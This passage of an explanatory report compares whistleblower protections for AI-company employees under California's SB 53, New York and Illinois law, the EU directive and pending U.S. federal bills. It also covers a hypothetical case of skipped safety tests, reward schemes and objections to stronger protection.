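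California makes retaliation easier to prove. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, an employee must show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. But this helps only if the report was protected. Child-safety concerns would not usually involve a catastrophic risk, so the executive would probably have had to show she was reporting a breach of some law.

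A court can also order a temporary remedy while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge must consider whether the company's action is frightening other covered employees. This could matter a good deal for whether disclosures lead to lasting change, because colleagues would see a court restrain the company within weeks instead of learning years later that the dismissal was illegal.

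The fine for retaliation is $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its framework. An employee can also sue for damages, which could far exceed the $10,000 fine.

### Whether anyone has to act

California protects an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, but it does not require anyone to act on the report. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking its framework, but LawAI found no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when the danger is lawful. It also found no clear power for the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, to make a company change its behaviour. No federal authority has clear jurisdiction either.

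In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch object that the law leaves too much to employees' consciences. An employee must decide whether a danger is catastrophic, whether her job makes her a covered employee, and whether a report is worth the risk. They think the state could solve part of this problem by interpreting the law generously.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

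Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception to state laws that protect only reports of illegal acts. Its general whistleblower law also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. The law covers contractors as well as employees. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before they go to a public body. New York's separate law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

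Illinois is a second exception. According to LawAI, the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An AI company employee in Chicago can therefore report some dangerous but lawful activities with legal protection that a colleague in San Francisco would lack.

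The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in many fields. Since 2 August 2026, it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and all of them may report to an authority without complaining internally first. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so the details vary.

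The directive also requires the competent national authority that receives a report to follow up diligently and give the whistleblower feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If nobody takes appropriate action in that time, the whistleblower may go public and keep the protection. Going public immediately can also be protected if there is an imminent danger. A regulator that ignores a serious report may therefore have to explain itself when the story appears in the press. Neither California nor New York offers whistleblowers anything comparable.

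### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending.

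A bill before the U.S. Congress would fill much of the gap left by older laws. It would protect staff who report breaches of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, or any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about security might have qualified, since the bill covers reports made inside a company as well as reports to officials. Reports to journalists and watchdog groups would probably remain unprotected.

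According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill would let a whistleblower who suffered retaliation complain to the Labor Department and then go to federal court. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and damages. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away or force them into private arbitration. AIWI generally approves of the bill but warns that it could leave out evaluators whom companies contract to test their models, and employees who report breaches of state AI laws.

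In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate voted on 14 July not to begin debating its version of the bill, and the House passed its own on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. By the end of November, members were still arguing over the contents of the final bill, and it was uncertain whether the amendment would be included. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

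Federal whistleblower laws usually leave stronger state protections in place, so Grassley's bill would be unlikely to displace California's. The main threat to SB 53 is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft also contained whistleblower protections. Obernolte and Trahan later split it into 11 bills, including the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules for the most capable models. Trahan's office said the proposal would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

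SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. This could affect whistleblowers even if Congress left California's ban on retaliation alone. An employee who is not a covered employee is protected only when she reports a breach of law. If Congress cancelled the state's duty to follow a framework without replacing it, a company that broke its framework would no longer be breaking the law. If Congress created an equivalent federal duty, California's general whistleblower law would still protect her, because it also covers reports of federal violations.

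In a December 2025 letter to congressional leaders, whistleblower groups opposed any federal override of state AI laws (Transparency International U.S., *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). They may get part of what they want. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

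### An example: a model released without the promised tests

Suppose a large AI company promises in its safety framework to spend two weeks testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An engineer learns that the company released its latest model after three days of these tests but said in its launch report that it had followed the framework. Whether the law protects her if she reports this depends on where she works.

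| Place of work | What she needs reason to believe | Whom she can safely tell | If she is a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company broke its framework or misled the public about it | A manager or a government agency, including the Attorney General | Probably no protection |
| European Union | The company broke its duties under the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in some circumstances | Protected |
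| A US state that protects only reports of illegal acts and has no AI law | The company broke some other law, for example by misleading investors | Depends on that law | Depends on that law |

In California she only has to reasonably believe that the company broke the law; she doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. She could still lose because of the framework's wording. If it says only that the company "may consider" two weeks of testing, testing for three days might not violate it. The company could also argue that it had changed the framework just before the release and still had some of its 30 days left to publish the new version.

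The model might also be too small. SB 53 requires a framework for "frontier models", which took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If the engineer's model was below that threshold, skipping the tests might not violate SB 53. She would then have to argue that the model posed a catastrophic risk. The law sets no minimum model size for that argument, but she would have to be a covered employee, and her company must have trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold.

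The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold, poses systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. A company that breaks its framework does not automatically breach the Act, because it may be able to show that it met its duties in another way. But skipping most of the promised tests would give the engineer reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, which she could report anonymously to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

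In the third location, the engineer would have to find a law that covered her case. The skipped tests might not break any law there, and a breach of California's rules might not count. Bloomberg Government explains that if her employer is listed on a stock exchange, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect her if she reports that the company misled its investors. Because Anthropic sold shares in November, the act could help one of its employees if the company's statements to investors about testing were false and important enough to affect them. Grassley's bill would help the engineer if the missing tests left a substantial and specific danger, but it would help her less if she could show only that the company had broken a promise.

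Legal protection doesn't guarantee in any of the three places that the company will run the missing eleven days of tests. California could fine the company, but the fine might cost less than delaying a release. The EU can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, so a report there is more likely to affect the model itself.

### Paying whistleblowers

Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty that results from their information, perhaps the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays. Money was part of the motive in 27% of their cases, although rewards were rarely available. The SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold, an average of about $5 million.

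Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers. In industries without such rewards, they exposed 14%. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may explain only part of the gap.

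The same formula would pay much less under SB 53. A whistleblower's share of the maximum $1 million penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. A share of an EU fine could be much larger, but the directive offers no rewards, and neither does Grassley's bill. The False Claims Act might help if a company lied about safety tests to sell a model to the Pentagon, because an employee could sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

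Rewards could also make a whistleblower less convincing. Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon were hard to dismiss partly because speaking out threatened to cost them money. A company could more easily portray someone who stood to gain millions as greedy. The whistleblower's motive matters less to a regulator who can check the documents than to colleagues deciding whether to trust the person. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, so removing the penalty for speaking may matter more for many AI staff than adding a reward.

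### Objections to stronger protection

Companies can fairly complain that "substantial and specific danger" is vague. A manager may not know which complaints the law protects, and an employee who performs badly could describe any disagreement as a danger. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold think the standard would probably exclude highly speculative fears about the future. SB 53's numerical thresholds are more exact, but employees have to guess whether a new technology could injure more than 50 people.

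False alarms do less harm when they go to officials in confidence than when they go to the press, but they still take up time. Suppose an office receives 200 reports a year, 20 of which describe serious dangers, and has enough staff to investigate 50. If it chose at random, it would reach only about five of the serious ones. An experienced office would choose better, but it would need people who can judge AI safety tests, and AI companies can pay them far more. LawAI says California's agencies need specialist expertise for this work. Beri and Baker add that an office that handles tips badly will receive fewer of them, so poor staffing could gradually undo the benefit of protection.

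The risk to trade secrets is a stronger objection, because a law that protected every disclosure would let employees take valuable methods to a competitor. SB 53 and Grassley's bill avoid this by limiting who may receive a report. California also exempts whistleblower reports from its public records law and tells officials to consider trade secrets and national security before passing them on. A government office that collected many such reports could become a target for spies, which is a reason to give it good security and have it ask whistleblowers for only the detail it needs.

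Because of this secrecy, other staff learn even less from a confidential report than from an anonymous leak. Five engineers at one company could each report the same problem without learning that the other four had done so. Legal channels may therefore give the government more information but do little to weaken the norm of silence.

### Disclosures already made

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised totals each year, starting on 1 January 2027, of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Until then, outsiders have little way of knowing how often staff have used the law. They would also struggle to tell whether an employee's report contributed to the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November. The totals will leave out reports by employees the law does not cover. A low number could mean that staff saw few dangers, feared retaliation or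 did not know about the law.

Some earlier disclosures reached regulators. In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI staff argued in a letter to the SEC that the company's confidentiality agreements broke the SEC's rule against contracts that stop people from reporting to it. Press coverage had already led OpenAI to promise changes to its exit papers. It is unclear how much Shane Jones's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission contributed to Microsoft's changes, since he had also gone to the Senate.

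Andreas Kirsch's complaint about Google's lifetime gag clause shows how little legal protection may achieve by itself. The law barred Google from retaliating against him, but the company gave way only after he had resigned and published the clause. He had made his protected complaint inside the company, so no public body had to respond to it.
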